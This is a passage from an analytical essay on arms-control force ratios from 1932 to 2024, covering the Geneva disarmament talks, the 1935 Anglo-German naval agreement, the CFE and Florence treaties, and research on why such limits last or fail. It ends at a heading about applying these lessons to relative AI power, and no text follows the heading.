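Other countries could satisfy Germany's claim to equality by disarming to its level or by letting it rearm to theirs. Japan's 1934 proposal for a common upper limit on navies left the same choice open. In September 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, insisted that Germany had "never demanded rearmament up to the level of her neighbors". In the same speech, reprinted by ibiblio, he asked that Germany be as free as every other country to adapt its forces to its needs. His defence minister, Kurt von Schleicher,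 had already warned in a broadcast that Germany would reorganise its army if the others kept refusing it equality.

### What the republic asked for

In April 1932, as support for the Nazis was rising, Papen's predecessor, Heinrich Brüning, offered the British and Americans a replacement for the Versailles limits. German soldiers would serve for six years instead of twelve, and Germany would have 200,000 troops instead of 100,000. It would continue to do without tanks and other "offensive" weapons if every other country gave them up too. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004) recounts that Prime Minister MacDonald and the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, agreed that this could form the basis of a settlement. The French prime minister, André Tardieu, then sent word that he could not come to Geneva to discuss it because he had laryngitis.

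Brüning lost office a month later. John Wheeler-Bennett, who wrote a history of the conference in 1934, thought that Tardieu's absence had helped to clear the way for Hitler. This probably overstates the role of disarmament, since Brüning fell because of his emergency decrees and land policy. But he needed a success abroad, and his offer was mild by later standards. If all 200,000 men had served six years, about 33,000 trained soldiers would have left the army each year. That was four times as many as under Versailles, but far fewer than a conscript army would produce. France objected that Germany would double its army while France gave up its heavy weapons and got no promise of help in return.

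In June, President Hoover proposed cutting world arms spending by a third and abolishing tanks, bombers and heavy guns. France complained that the plan ignored security, and Britain rejected nearly all of it. Germany walked out in July and announced in September that it would not return until the other powers accepted its claim to equality. Britain gave way first. On 10 November its foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, said it was not "practical politics" to restrict one great people forever while its neighbours accepted limits only for a fixed period.

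On 11 December 1932 Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States signed a declaration. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The War Debts Tangle* (1933), Britain, France and Italy accepted German equality of rights as one of the conference's aims, within "a system providing for the security of all nations". The declaration set no army size and no date. Germany could read it as granting equality immediately, and France could read it as promising equality once France was safe.

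On 27 January 1933 Schleicher, by then chancellor, announced Germany's return to the conference. He said that Germany would never sign anything that distinguished between victors and vanquished, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Security for All* (1933). He resigned the next day, and Hitler took office on 30 January. The republic had won the principle of equality seven weeks earlier, but it had not gained any additional soldiers.

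### The MacDonald plan

MacDonald told Parliament that he went to Geneva in March 1933 because every report warned that the conference might soon collapse (Hansard, 1933). On 16 March he presented a complete treaty. Earlier drafts had left the numbers blank, but the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933) gives an army size for each country in continental Europe.

| | Troops at home | Total, with overseas troops |
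|---|---|---|
| Germany | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| France | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Italy | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Poland | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Romania | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Yugoslavia | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Belgium | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Soviet Union | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The plan would have given Germany parity with France in Europe, where the German army had been less than a third the size of the French in 1929. German newspapers still saw no equality in it. They compared Germany's 200,000 men with a combined 775,000 for France, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Belgium, according to Papers Past's *Arms Proposals*. That total includes French and Belgian troops overseas. Without them, the four allies would have had 560,000 men, and Germany would have had 36% of their combined strength instead of 26%.

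The length of service mattered as much as the totals. The draft would have limited most soldiers in Europe to eight months of service, so a country with an average of 200,000 men under arms could have trained up to 300,000 a year. The number would have been somewhat lower after allowing for officers and other long-serving men, whose share the draft left blank. The Versailles limits were largely meant to stop Germany from building a trained reserve in this way.

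In other respects the plan kept Germany behind. Each of the six largest air powers could have 500 military aircraft, while countries the plan did not list had to stay at their January 1933 level, which for Germany was officially zero. The plan limited tanks to 16 tons, but the British postponed the question of lighter tanks. American diplomats worried about a race in weapons that the treaty permitted without limiting their number. They suggested fixing the amount of equipment per 1,000 soldiers, according to the U.S. State Department. Germany was to reach full equality within about five years.

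### Why France wanted guarantees first

In 1919, France agreed not to occupy the Rhineland permanently in exchange for a British and American promise to defend France against Germany. The U.S. Senate refused to ratify the promise, and Britain then withdrew its own. France had a larger army than Germany but no certain ally of its own size. Because Germany had more people and more industry, an equal limit on soldiers would have left France weaker in a long war.

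In the terms of Fearon's and Chadefaux's models, France was a declining state being asked to speed up its decline. Such a state could accept if compensated, and France asked for a guarantee. MacDonald's plan offered consultation instead. If a country broke or threatened to break the 1928 pact against war, any five parties that included at least one of seven named powers could call a conference. Its decisions would need the agreement of all seven powers and a majority of the other governments, not counting the parties to the dispute. Any one of Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union could therefore block a response to a German attack on France. Even if the conference was unanimous, its members had no duty to send troops.

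In June 1933 the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, accepted most of the plan on the condition that France would reduce its arms only after the inspectors had shown for four years that they could supervise Germany's. Britain and the United States agreed in September. Temperley, a British general at the conference, thought calling this a "trial" made German acceptance hopeless because it treated Germany like a convict on parole. But the French knew about many of Germany's evasions, so it was reasonable for them to test the inspectors before destroying any guns.

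Davies argues that France conceded more than any other power. It had begun by demanding British and American guarantees, an international force and the permanent disarmament of Germany. By September 1933 it had dropped all three demands, while Britain and the United States had hardly moved. The comparison is fair but limited, because a government that starts with larger demands has more to give up. One of the officials behind Tardieu's original plan had admitted privately that its central idea was real only "as a tactic". The British were no more sincere about their own plan, which Foreign Office officials called "simply a demonstration for internal consumption".

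### Open rearmament

Germany left the conference on 14 October 1933 and also withdrew from the League. Hitler then offered to accept an army of 300,000 men and an air force half the size of France's, under international supervision. The French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, ended those talks on 17 April 1934, citing the size of the German defence budget. The conference adjourned for good in June.

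| Date | Size of the German army | Origin of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1932 | 200,000, serving six years | Brüning's offer | Tardieu did not come to discuss it |
| March 1933 | 200,000, mostly serving eight months | MacDonald's plan | France asked for a four-year trial, and Germany left |
| After October 1933 | 300,000 | Hitler's offer | France refused |
| March 1935 | 36 divisions, about 550,000 | Hitler's decree | The League condemned it |

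In March 1935 Germany stopped hiding its rearmament. On 9 March it told foreign attachés that it had an air force, and on 16 March Hitler brought back conscription. According to The History Place, the new army was to have 36 divisions, compared with the ten that Versailles allowed. According to Hwb, a Welsh schools service, it reached a peacetime strength of 550,000 men within two years. Hitler claimed that Germany had kept its side of the Versailles bargain and that the victors had not. France had extended its conscripts' service to two years on 15 March because of German rearmament.

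Britain, France and Italy rebuked Germany at a meeting in Stresa, Italy, in April. The League's Council then resolved that no country could free itself from a treaty without the other parties' consent, according to ibiblio. Neither the meeting nor the resolution imposed a penalty. In a speech on 21 May, Hitler rejected the resolution but promised to keep every treaty that Germany had signed voluntarily.

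On 7 March 1936 German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland. This broke both the Versailles terms and the freely signed Locarno agreements, and it put German soldiers between France and the Ruhr.

Allied consent in 1932 to a German army of 200,000 men might not have kept it at that size. Brüning's government might have kept to the limit, because it wanted loans, trade and a settlement. Hitler's government would have inherited the same agreement nine months later, along with twice as many trained soldiers. The concession had more value in 1932 because it might have helped a moderate government survive, though nobody can test this. By 1935 Germany could expand its army without the other powers' consent, so they could no longer trade that consent for a limit on its size. They could still hope to do so at sea, where rearmament takes longer.

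### The terms of June 1935

Hitler had offered in his May speech to limit the German navy to 35% of the British. Talks began in London on 4 June. Joachim von Ribbentrop, Hitler's special envoy, demanded that Britain accept the ratio before discussing anything else. Simon objected angrily and left the room. The British cabinet accepted the ratio the next day, and the two governments signed the agreement on 18 June.

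The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) sets out a permanent ratio of 35:100 between Germany's fleet and the combined fleets of the British Commonwealth. The ratio also applied to each class of ship, although later agreements could shift tonnage from one class to another. Germany would keep to it whatever other countries built. If "abnormal and exceptional construction" elsewhere upset the balance, Germany could ask Britain to re-examine the situation, but the ratio would stand unless both agreed to change it.

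The agreement made an exception for submarines, allowing Germany as many tons as the Commonwealth. Germany undertook to keep no more than 45% of the Commonwealth's tonnage unless it decided that circumstances required more. It then had to notify Britain and hold a "friendly discussion" before going above 45%, but Britain could not veto the increase.

A week later the First Lord of the Admiralty gave Parliament the tonnages that Germany could have at the end of 1936 (Hansard, 1935). He left out aircraft carriers, but their tonnage can be calculated from the British ceiling.

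| | British tonnage | Germany's share | German tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 474,750 | 35% | 166,163 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 35% | 47,250 |
| Cruisers | 339,000 | 35% | 118,650 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 35% | 52,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 45% | 23,715 |
| Total | 1,151,450 | 35% | 403,008 |

The German classes add up to 408,278 tons, 5,270 more than the total allowed, so the extra submarines had to come out of Germany's allowance for other ships. If Germany built submarines up to the British level, it would have to give up about 34,000 tons elsewhere, nearly the weight of one of the largest battleships then allowed. That loss would matter more to a navy that wanted battleships.

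The total was almost four times the roughly 106,000 tons that Versailles had allowed, excluding small torpedo boats. German officials claimed more, and a writer giving their view put the battleship allowance at 183,750 tons, according to Papers Past. This is 35% of the 525,000 tons in the Washington Treaty, whereas the British had based their figure on the 15 ships they kept after 1930. The difference of 17,600 tons mattered little in practice, because once the naval treaties expired, Germany could have 35% of whatever tonnage the Commonwealth actually possessed. Every 100,000 tons that Britain built against Japan or Italy would then entitle Germany to another 35,000.

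### Britain's reasons and Hitler's

Britain's strongest argument for the agreement concerned Japan, which would soon be free of the naval limits. The Admiralty warned that Britain could not face Japan and Germany together, according to RGS History's *Britain, France, the Germans, Continental Wars and the Perils of Diplomacy* (2015). The Admiralty described 35% as the highest figure it could accept for any European navy.

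A rough calculation shows how tight Britain's margin was. If the British fleet had a strength of 100, Japan's 60 and Germany's 35, Britain could send 60 to Asia to match Japan and keep 40 at home. By Lanchester's square law, the home fleet would beat the German fleet with √(40² − 35²), or about 19, remaining. It would lose to a German fleet of 50. It would also lose to a German fleet of 35 if Japan's fleet grew to 70, because matching Japan would leave only 30 at home. Britain was limiting Germany's fleet just as it lost the limit on Japan's, and it would not have had enough ships to face an Italian fleet as well.

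Britain also doubted that waiting would bring better terms. *The Spectator*, in *News of the Week* (1935), observed that whenever the other powers ignored a German offer to limit arms, the next offer set a higher limit. Simon had told ministers in December 1934 that refusing to legalise German rearmament made sense only if Britain meant to prevent it. The government had already ruled out going to war to stop it.

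The Admiralty had a more technical reason to favour applying the ratio to each class of ship. Its planners thought the most dangerous German navy would consist of submarines, cruisers and pocket battleships that hunted merchant ships, and that a small copy of the British fleet would be much easier to defeat. The agreement pushed Germany towards building such a copy by dividing its tonnage in British proportions, but the submarine clause still gave Germany a way to build the more dangerous fleet.

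Hoerber (2009) argues in *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939* that Hitler saw the agreement as a first step towards a lasting alliance between two "Aryan" peoples. Germany would leave the seas to Britain, which in return would leave the continent to Germany. The limit was a small concession, because Hitler gave his army and air force priority over the navy for steel. Admiral Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy, thought 35% was too little, but Hitler overruled him.

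The British never agreed to give Hitler a free hand in Europe. They hoped that the agreement would lead to a general naval treaty and bring Germany back into normal diplomacy. Each government therefore thought it had won a concession that the other had not made. The notes contain no reference to Poland, Austria or the Soviet Union, and Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain first learned of the supposed bargain from Hitler in September 1938.

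### France builds past its limits

In April, Britain joined France and Italy in condemning Germany's breach of Versailles. In June, it agreed to a new German navy without French or Italian consent. According to Papers Past, British officials said the agreement would stand whatever other powers thought. France replied that one signatory could not release Germany from a treaty signed by many. The French had a good legal case, and Britain had just supported the same principle at the League.

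The French also disliked the 35 percent figure. The Washington treaty had given France a third of Britain's tonnage in capital ships, and Germany was now to have slightly more than a third. Germany's allowance was 95% of France's 175,000 tons on the British figures and 105% on the German figures. The New Republic's *Britain Veers Toward Germany* pointed out that France had two coasts to defend and Germany only one. Germany also had more merchant ships and a stronger shipbuilding industry. The magazine reported that France would now claim more than its Washington ratio.

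French ministers were trying to escape that ratio before the agreement. The American ambassador reported that in December 1934 they told parliamentary committees that Japan's withdrawal would leave France free to build its navy as it chose (Straus, in *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State*). But the limits applied until the end of 1936. Under the building holiday extended in London in 1930, France could start no more than 70,000 tons of new battleships before 1937. The Dunkerque and her sister ship had used 53,000. In October 1935 France began the Richelieu, of 35,000 tons, which brought the total to 88,000 and exceeded the limit. The Jean Bart, begun in December 1936, brought it to 123,000.

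France had a partial excuse for its breach, since it had signed the 1930 treaty but still had not ratified it in 1933. It also had to take account of Italy's two new battleships, so the Anglo-German agreement was not the only cause. But the agreement made it hard for Britain to object, because Britain had just excused a far larger breach by Germany.

### What Germany built

Hoerber lists the German capital ships with their actual weights and completion dates. The percentages are the ships' tonnage as a share of the 525,000 tons that the Washington treaty allowed Britain.

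| | Tons | Share of 525,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two old battleships from 1908 | 26,382 | 5% |
| Three pocket battleships, 1933 to 1936 | 35,900 | 7% |
| Gneisenau and Scharnhorst, 1938 and 1939 | 63,600 | 12% |
| In service by April 1939 | 125,882 | 24% |
| Bismarck and Tirpitz, 1940 to 1941 | 84,600 | 16% |
| Total | 210,482 | 40% |

When Hitler denounced the agreement, Germany had about two-thirds of the battleship tonnage the agreement allowed. Two ships older than the First World War made up a fifth of what it had. In 1935, according to TIME, Germany announced plans for aircraft carriers totalling 47,000 tons, but it never finished one. The navy lacked shipyards, skilled workers, steel and the foreign currency to buy raw materials. British and German experts both expected that it would not reach 35% until about 1942.

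Whether Germany exceeds the limit in the final row depends on which British ships are counted. Britain began five new battleships of 35,000 tons each in 1937. Counting them with the 15 older ships raises the British total to about 650,000 tons and lowers Germany's share to 32%.

German ships were also heavier than Germany admitted. It declared the Scharnhorst and Gneisenau at 26,000 tons each, the Bismarck and Tirpitz at 35,000 each, and the pocket battleships at 10,000 each. With these figures, the total is about 178,400 tons, or 34% of the Washington ceiling, which is within the agreed 35%. The actual total was about 32,000 tons higher, a difference of almost one battleship. This put the programme 26,700 tons over the limit, if one uses the ceiling German officials had chosen.

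### The denunciation and the dispute over it

In 1937 Britain and Germany also agreed to exchange information about their ships. In December 1938 Germany gave notice that it would build submarines up to the British level, citing the Soviet navy. The two governments held the talks that the 1935 terms required, but Germany did not change its plans. In January 1939 Hitler gave the navy first claim on money and materials for Plan Z, which called for ten battleships, eight carriers and 249 submarines. That fleet would have exceeded the 35 percent limit.

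On 31 March 1939 Britain promised to defend Poland, and on 28 April Hitler denounced the naval agreement, which had lasted three years and ten months. The German Government argued in a memorandum that Britain's "encirclement policy" had removed the basis of the agreement. In *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*, the British Government correctly replied that the 1935 notes were expressly permanent and laid down how the parties could change them, but the reply had no effect. The agreement was meant to be permanent and had no notice period, whereas the Washington Treaty had obliged Japan to give two years' warning.

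Some historians regard the agreement as sensible. Hoerber places it within Britain's long effort to limit navies by treaty and to bring Germany back as an equal partner. Joseph Maiolo, a historian of the two navies, argues that Britain gained because Germany spent its scarce steel on battleships rather than on raiders and submarines. Germany was going to build a navy anyway, so Britain gave up nothing it could otherwise have kept by agreeing to the 35 percent limit.

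Critics of the agreement focus on its effect on land. Best (1981), in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*, describes how it damaged the efforts of Britain, France and Italy to oppose Hitler together, when Anglo-French unity was essential. He calls it an important first step in appeasement, Britain's policy of making concessions to Hitler in the hope of avoiding war. On this view, Germany received a more favourable treaty in June despite having broken an earlier one in March.

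The ratio could not have restrained Germany much by 1939, because Germany could not have built up to it before 1942. Maiolo's argument that the agreement influenced the kinds of ship Germany built is stronger, but the agreement may have had little effect there too. When a senior German planner, Hellmuth Heye, recommended a fleet of raiders in 1938, Hitler still preferred battleships for their prestige. He also chose battleships in Plan Z, when he no longer intended to respect the ratio.

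Critics can also overstate the harm the agreement did. Japan had already given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, Italy was preparing to invade Ethiopia, and France had been considering larger battleships for months. The Stresa front would probably have broken over Ethiopia even without the naval agreement. Still, Britain accepted diplomatic damage in 1935 in return for a limit that German shipyard capacity already imposed. It might have been just as safe at sea for the next few years if it had refused to sign, though the Admiralty could not be sure of that when Ribbentrop arrived.

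## Later force ratios in Europe, and what separates those that lasted

Every interwar force ratio had ended by the time war began in September 1939. Two European agreements from the 1990s are a test of whether growth, resentment or a change of government always destroys such agreements. The one that limited the forces of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact collapsed, but the one that limited armies that had just fought each other in the former Yugoslavia was still in effect in 2024.

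### Equal ceilings for two alliances

In November 1990, sixteen members of NATO and six of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). The treaty's stated purpose was to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive.

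The treaty also limited where the weapons could be. Each alliance could keep at most 16,500 tanks with active units and had to store the rest in declared depots. It could place at most 15,300 in the broad middle of the continent, which left 4,700 for the northern and southern flanks. Each alliance divided its allowance among its members. No single state could hold more than a third of the permitted weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE Treaty at a Glance*.

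The Washington negotiators measured ships by weight, so a bigger ship used up more of the allowance. The 1990 treaty limited the number of weapons instead, so an old tank counted as much as a new one. It defined a tank, in most cases, as a tracked vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle.

The parties destroyed tens of thousands of weapons, but estimates vary. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, gives estimates from 50,000 to more than 70,000, depending on the years included. Simonet (2025) puts the total above 72,000, and NATO puts it above 100,000. Even the lowest estimate is 63% of the 78,800 weapons that one alliance could keep. Simonet also counts more than 5,500 on-site inspections.

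### When states change sides

By the time the treaty came into force in November 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved. Eight successor states had divided the Soviet allowance among themselves, so the break-up of a party did not end the treaty. The flank limits caused more trouble because they now applied to parts of Russia and Ukraine, restricting how both countries could move forces on their own territory. In 1996 the parties redrew the flank zones but did not change the numbers.

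If a state announced that it was leaving its alliance or joining the other one, any party could call for a conference, but the treaty did not adjust the limits automatically. Suppose two alliances may have 100 tanks each, and a member with 10 tanks moves from one to the other. The ratio becomes 110:90, or 1.22 to 1, without anyone building a tank. Something similar happened when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. The Arms Control Association's *Endgame* calculates that the existing rules allowed the enlarged alliance 89,026 weapons, 13% more than the original ceiling, although it actually had 64,091.

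Russia had a stronger complaint about the treaty's structure than about the size of NATO's forces. In January 2007 the 22 NATO members that belonged to the treaty declared 61,281 weapons, well below the 1990 ceiling. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had by then joined NATO without joining the treaty, so it set no limit on forces in those countries.

In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the limits on the two blocs with ceilings for each country and for each country's territory. It was open to new members and required a host's consent to foreign forces. For the enlarged NATO it proposed national ceilings totalling 80,472 weapons, almost a tenth less than the old rules allowed. Russia ratified it, but the NATO states refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit where the treaty was signed.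 Russia reduced its munitions in Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006, but the dispute over breakaway regions in both countries continued and kept the parties from putting the new ceilings into effect.

In June 2007 Russia demanded that NATO accept a lower total and that the adapted treaty be applied at least temporarily, along with four other changes. The other parties did not agree. On 12 December Russia suspended the original treaty, ended inspections and stopped sending detailed data. NATO members stopped meeting their obligations to Russia in 2011. In June 2023, more than a year after invading Ukraine, Russia gave the required 150 days' notice of withdrawal. It cited NATO's new members, the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and transfers of conventional arms, presumably to Ukraine.

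Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". Germany explained that its duties had become largely one-sided without Russia, according to the Dutch government's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the official record of the treaty's membership. France said it had suspended the treaty rather than withdrawing so that the treaty might one day resume. Only Russia has left, but the treaty no longer limits the main armies in Europe.

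Graef traces the collapse to the failure of Russia and the West to agree on Russia's place in Europe. Lippert (2024), in *How conventional arms control failures caused the Russo-Ukraine War*, puts more weight on the arms limits themselves and argues that Russia tried to revise them because the military balance with NATO was getting worse. Graef's explanation fits the numbers better, since NATO had far fewer weapons than the 1990 treaty allowed when Russia suspended it. Under either explanation, the ratio was upset by states changing alliances rather than by economic growth, and the parties could not agree on what political concessions should accompany an adjustment.

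### Five to two to two

The Dayton peace agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, required the former enemies to negotiate limits on the same five kinds of weapon. If they failed, the agreement would impose limits in the ratio 5:2:2 on Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia and Bosnia, based roughly on population. The 1991 census counted about 10.4 million people in Serbia and Montenegro, 4.8 million in Croatia and 4.4 million in Bosnia, a ratio of 5:2.3:2.1.

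Yugoslavia could keep 75% of the weapons it already had, and Croatia and Bosnia could each have 30% of that original total. Two-thirds of Bosnia's share went to the Bosniak-Croat Federation and one-third to the Serb Republic. The agreement that the parties signed in Florence in June 1996 followed this formula, allowing Yugoslavia 1,025 tanks and Croatia and Bosnia 410 each.

Yugoslavia seemed to have only a small advantage over its two neighbours combined, at 5 to 4. But the formula set ratios between states, and the likely sides in a new war did not match state borders. If the Bosnian Serbs had fought on Yugoslavia's side again, the ratio would have been 5.67 to 3.33, or 1.7 to 1.

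The fallback in the Dayton agreement changed the bargaining because a party that rejected every offer in 1996 would still have been bound by the 5:2:2 limits. At Washington in 1921, a country that refused the terms could have gone on building its navy.

The parties inspected one another with help from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of European, North American and Central Asian states. When Montenegro became independent in 2006, it joined the agreement and took over part of the old Yugoslav allowance. Bosnia had merged its two armies by then. The OSCE handed supervision to the four governments at the end of 2014.

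The parties to the Florence Agreement have not fought one another since they signed it, and the 1999 war over Kosovo involved no combat between them, according to an appendix by Lippert. The agreement shows that a force ratio can last for decades, but it is weaker evidence that the ratio kept the peace. NATO led a peacekeeping force in Bosnia until 2004, and Croatia joined the alliance in 2009 and Montenegro in 2017. A Serbian attack on either would now mean war with NATO, whose forces are far larger than any army the ratio covers.

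### When the stronger side gives ground

Lippert's (2025) thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, includes an early version of a study by Lippert and Jordan Becker of 29 European agreements made since the First World War. They examined when the stronger side accepts a fall in its relative military power. They expected it to do so when it was short of resources and either saw the wider political order as stable or considered the existing balance dangerously unstable.

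The stronger side's relative position fell in seven cases and stayed the same in 22. No agreement made the weaker side the stronger one. The theory correctly predicted four of the seven reductions: the Washington Treaty, in which Britain gave up its lead for parity with the United States; the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles; the 1990 treaty, under which the Warsaw Pact destroyed or removed far more weapons than NATO; and the 1998 Belfast Agreement on Northern Ireland.

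It was wrong in six cases. It predicted reductions in the peace treaties after the First World War, the Spitsbergen treaty of 1920 and the agreements on the eastern Aegean islands, but none occurred. It predicted no reduction in a 1922 agreement between Soviet Russia and Finland, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 or the 2008 ceasefire in Georgia, but the stronger side made concessions in all three. By their figures, the 1935 agreement moved the ratio of British to German tonnage from 100:14 to 100:35. They suggest that Britain could accept this partly because it wanted better relations with Germany and expected the French army to help deter it.

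The theory was therefore right in 23 of 29 cases, while predicting "no change" every time would have been right in 22. Changing a single coding decision could remove this advantage. Lippert and Becker record no shortage of resources behind the London Treaty of 1930, although MacDonald's government wanted to spend less on the navy and the Depression had begun. If they had recorded a shortage, the theory would have predicted a reduction, and none occurred by their own coding.

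### Which agreements last

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) compares 22 agreements. Lippert scores the success of each from 0 to 1, mainly by how long it lasted and whether its parties later went to war. He also records whether it involved rival great powers, limited national forces, demilitarised an area or gave a separate body real authority to carry it out. He uses a computer program to group agreements with the same features and look for combinations that go with success or failure. This method, called qualitative comparative analysis, suits samples too small for ordinary statistics.

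Thirteen agreements count as full successes, five as partial successes and four as failures. The agreements most relevant to ratio treaties limited the national forces of rival great powers without a strong supervising body or a demilitarised area, and they did badly. The London naval treaties and the Anglo-German agreement scored 0, the 1990 treaty 0.4 and the 1987 missile treaty 0.6. Four interwar agreements that demilitarised islands or regulated the Turkish straits, without limiting anybody's total forces, all scored 1.

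Lippert scored three of the nine agreements that limited national forces as full successes: the settlements after the Second World War, the 1990 settlement on German reunification and the Florence Agreement. Of the thirteen without such limits, ten succeeded. This doesn't show that force limits cause failure, because governments negotiate them with the rivals they fear most, and those agreements would be the hardest to keep whatever their terms.

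Lippert's scores are open to dispute. He says the Washington Treaty expired after 13 years because its text said it would unless renewed, but it would have continued if Japan had not given notice. He gives the ceasefire in Georgia a score of 1, although Russia broke several of its terms. He acknowledges that recent agreements can score well because they have not yet had time to fail. He also finds that the agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine had the same four features, but by his measure the first two succeeded and the third failed.

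The 22 agreements fall into only nine of the sixteen possible combinations of the four features. Florence is the only agreement that limited national forces under strong outside supervision without involving rival great powers, so the study cannot show which of these features helped it last.

### What inspectors can see

Lippert expected supervision by an outside body to help because it discourages cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse such inspections. Arming is expensive, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to arm less, and a state could remove any fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere. But inspectors who see enough to prove that a state is keeping its word may also learn where it is weak.

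Their model shows how much inspection an agreement needs. In each period a state can pay k to build a forbidden weapon in secret. It succeeds with probability q, and if it does not, the other side detects the attempt with probability m. G is what the state would gain from having the weapon, compared with what it would get after being caught. S is the total value that the agreement saves by avoiding conflict, and d discounts gains in the next period, as in Chadefaux's model. The agreement can deter secret building if

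d[q + m(1 − q)]S ≥ dqG − k.

The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. The left side is the largest reward the state could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, since finishing the weapon also reveals it. Suppose d = 0.9, k = 0.05, S = 1 and G = 3. If secret building has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side must be able to detect it 16% of the time. The required detection rate rises to 43% if the chance of success is 20%, and to 78% if it is 30%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer inspection.

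There is also a limit to how much inspection a state can safely accept. The more the inspecting side learns, the better its prospects in a war or an arms race, until it would rather use what it knows than keep the agreement. If proving compliance takes more inspection than is safe, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

By this account, battleships were easy to limit because spies and newspapers could count them in the shipyards. The British Admiralty thought in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for numbers of ships or sizes of guns, and that other navies would readily notice a large excess in tonnage. The Admiralty was too confident about tonnage, since foreign estimates of the Yamato's weight were later too low.

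Armies were harder to limit because much of their strength lay in reserves. Trained reservists look like other civilians, and conscription let France or Germany expand their armies quickly. France would not accept limits on land forces without inspection, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover shortages in its own depots. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level" and that Britain could accept this only while other countries did not know. Ministers also worried that France would stop believing in the British guarantee at Locarno if it saw how little Britain had.

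Coe and Vaynman conclude that British resistance to inspection ruined the attempts at general disarmament. This is probably too strong for the conference of 1932 to 1934, where France wanted a guarantee as well as inspectors and Germany walked out over a four-year trial period. It still helps explain why the victors could inspect Germany in the 1920s, when they imposed the risk of inspection on Germany alone, but then could not agree on inspection for themselves.

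Coe and Vaynman's argument fits the 1990 treaty fairly well, though they do not discuss it. Tanks are smaller than battleships and easier to hide in sheds or move at night, so counting them meant letting a rival's officers into military bases. The parties reduced the risk by counting recognisable types of vehicle, from which inspectors could learn little about the quality of armour or electronics. The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about inspection during the missile talks of 1985 to 1987, deciding that inspectors would embarrass the army without weakening it.

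Such judgements can change back. Graef reports that since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia, Ukraine and several NATO members near the fighting have increasingly seen openness about their forces as a disadvantage. Information that is harmless in peacetime can help an enemy choose targets in a war, so states may become less willing to accept inspection just when their rivals most want reassurance.

A neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. The OSCE played roughly this role in the Florence Agreement, although the parties' own officers also took part in inspections. Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival may infiltrate the neutral body, as the CIA reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq then blocked visits to presidential palaces and security offices, apparently to protect Saddam Hussein from a coup, and the United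 States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

### The agreements compared

The clearest difference between the agreements that lasted and those that failed is that each failed agreement included a great power that came to want a different position and that no other state was willing to stop. Serbia was never such a power, because NATO was so much stronger. Inspection alone does not explain the difference, since Germany in the 1920s and the parties to the 1990 treaty accepted far more of it than the naval powers did, and their limits still broke down. Negotiating the limits did not guarantee that they would last either. Japan and Nazi Germany both abandoned limits they had freely accepted, while the Florence terms lasted despite coming close to being imposed. The table contains only one lasting ratio, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

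| | Imposed or negotiated | What it counted | Inspection | Revision | Exit | Duration | Cause of end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 | Imposed | Soldiers, weapons, warships | Victors' officers, until 1927 | League could change the army's permitted weapons | None | 15 years | Germany rearmed and nobody used force to stop it |
| Washington, 1922 | Negotiated | Tons of capital ships and carriers | None | Conference, with unanimous consent | Two years' notice | 13 years | Japan gave notice |
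| London, 1930 | Negotiated | Tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | None | Escalator clause | Fixed expiry for tonnage limits | 6 years | Expired after Japan rejected a new ratio |
| Anglo-German, 1935 | Negotiated | German tonnage as a share of British | None | By mutual consent | None | Almost 4 years | Hitler denounced it |
| Conventional forces, 1990 | Negotiated | Tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft, helicopters | By the parties, over 5,500 visits | Adapted treaty of 1999, never in force | 150 days' notice | 15 years until Russia's suspension, 31 until its withdrawal | Changed alliances, territorial disputes, war in Ukraine |
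| Florence, 1996 | Negotiated, with a fallback set at Dayton | The same five kinds of weapon | By the parties, with OSCE help | Parties adjusted it for Montenegro | No party has left | Still in effect in 2024 | Has not ended |

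## What the record suggests for fixing relative AI power

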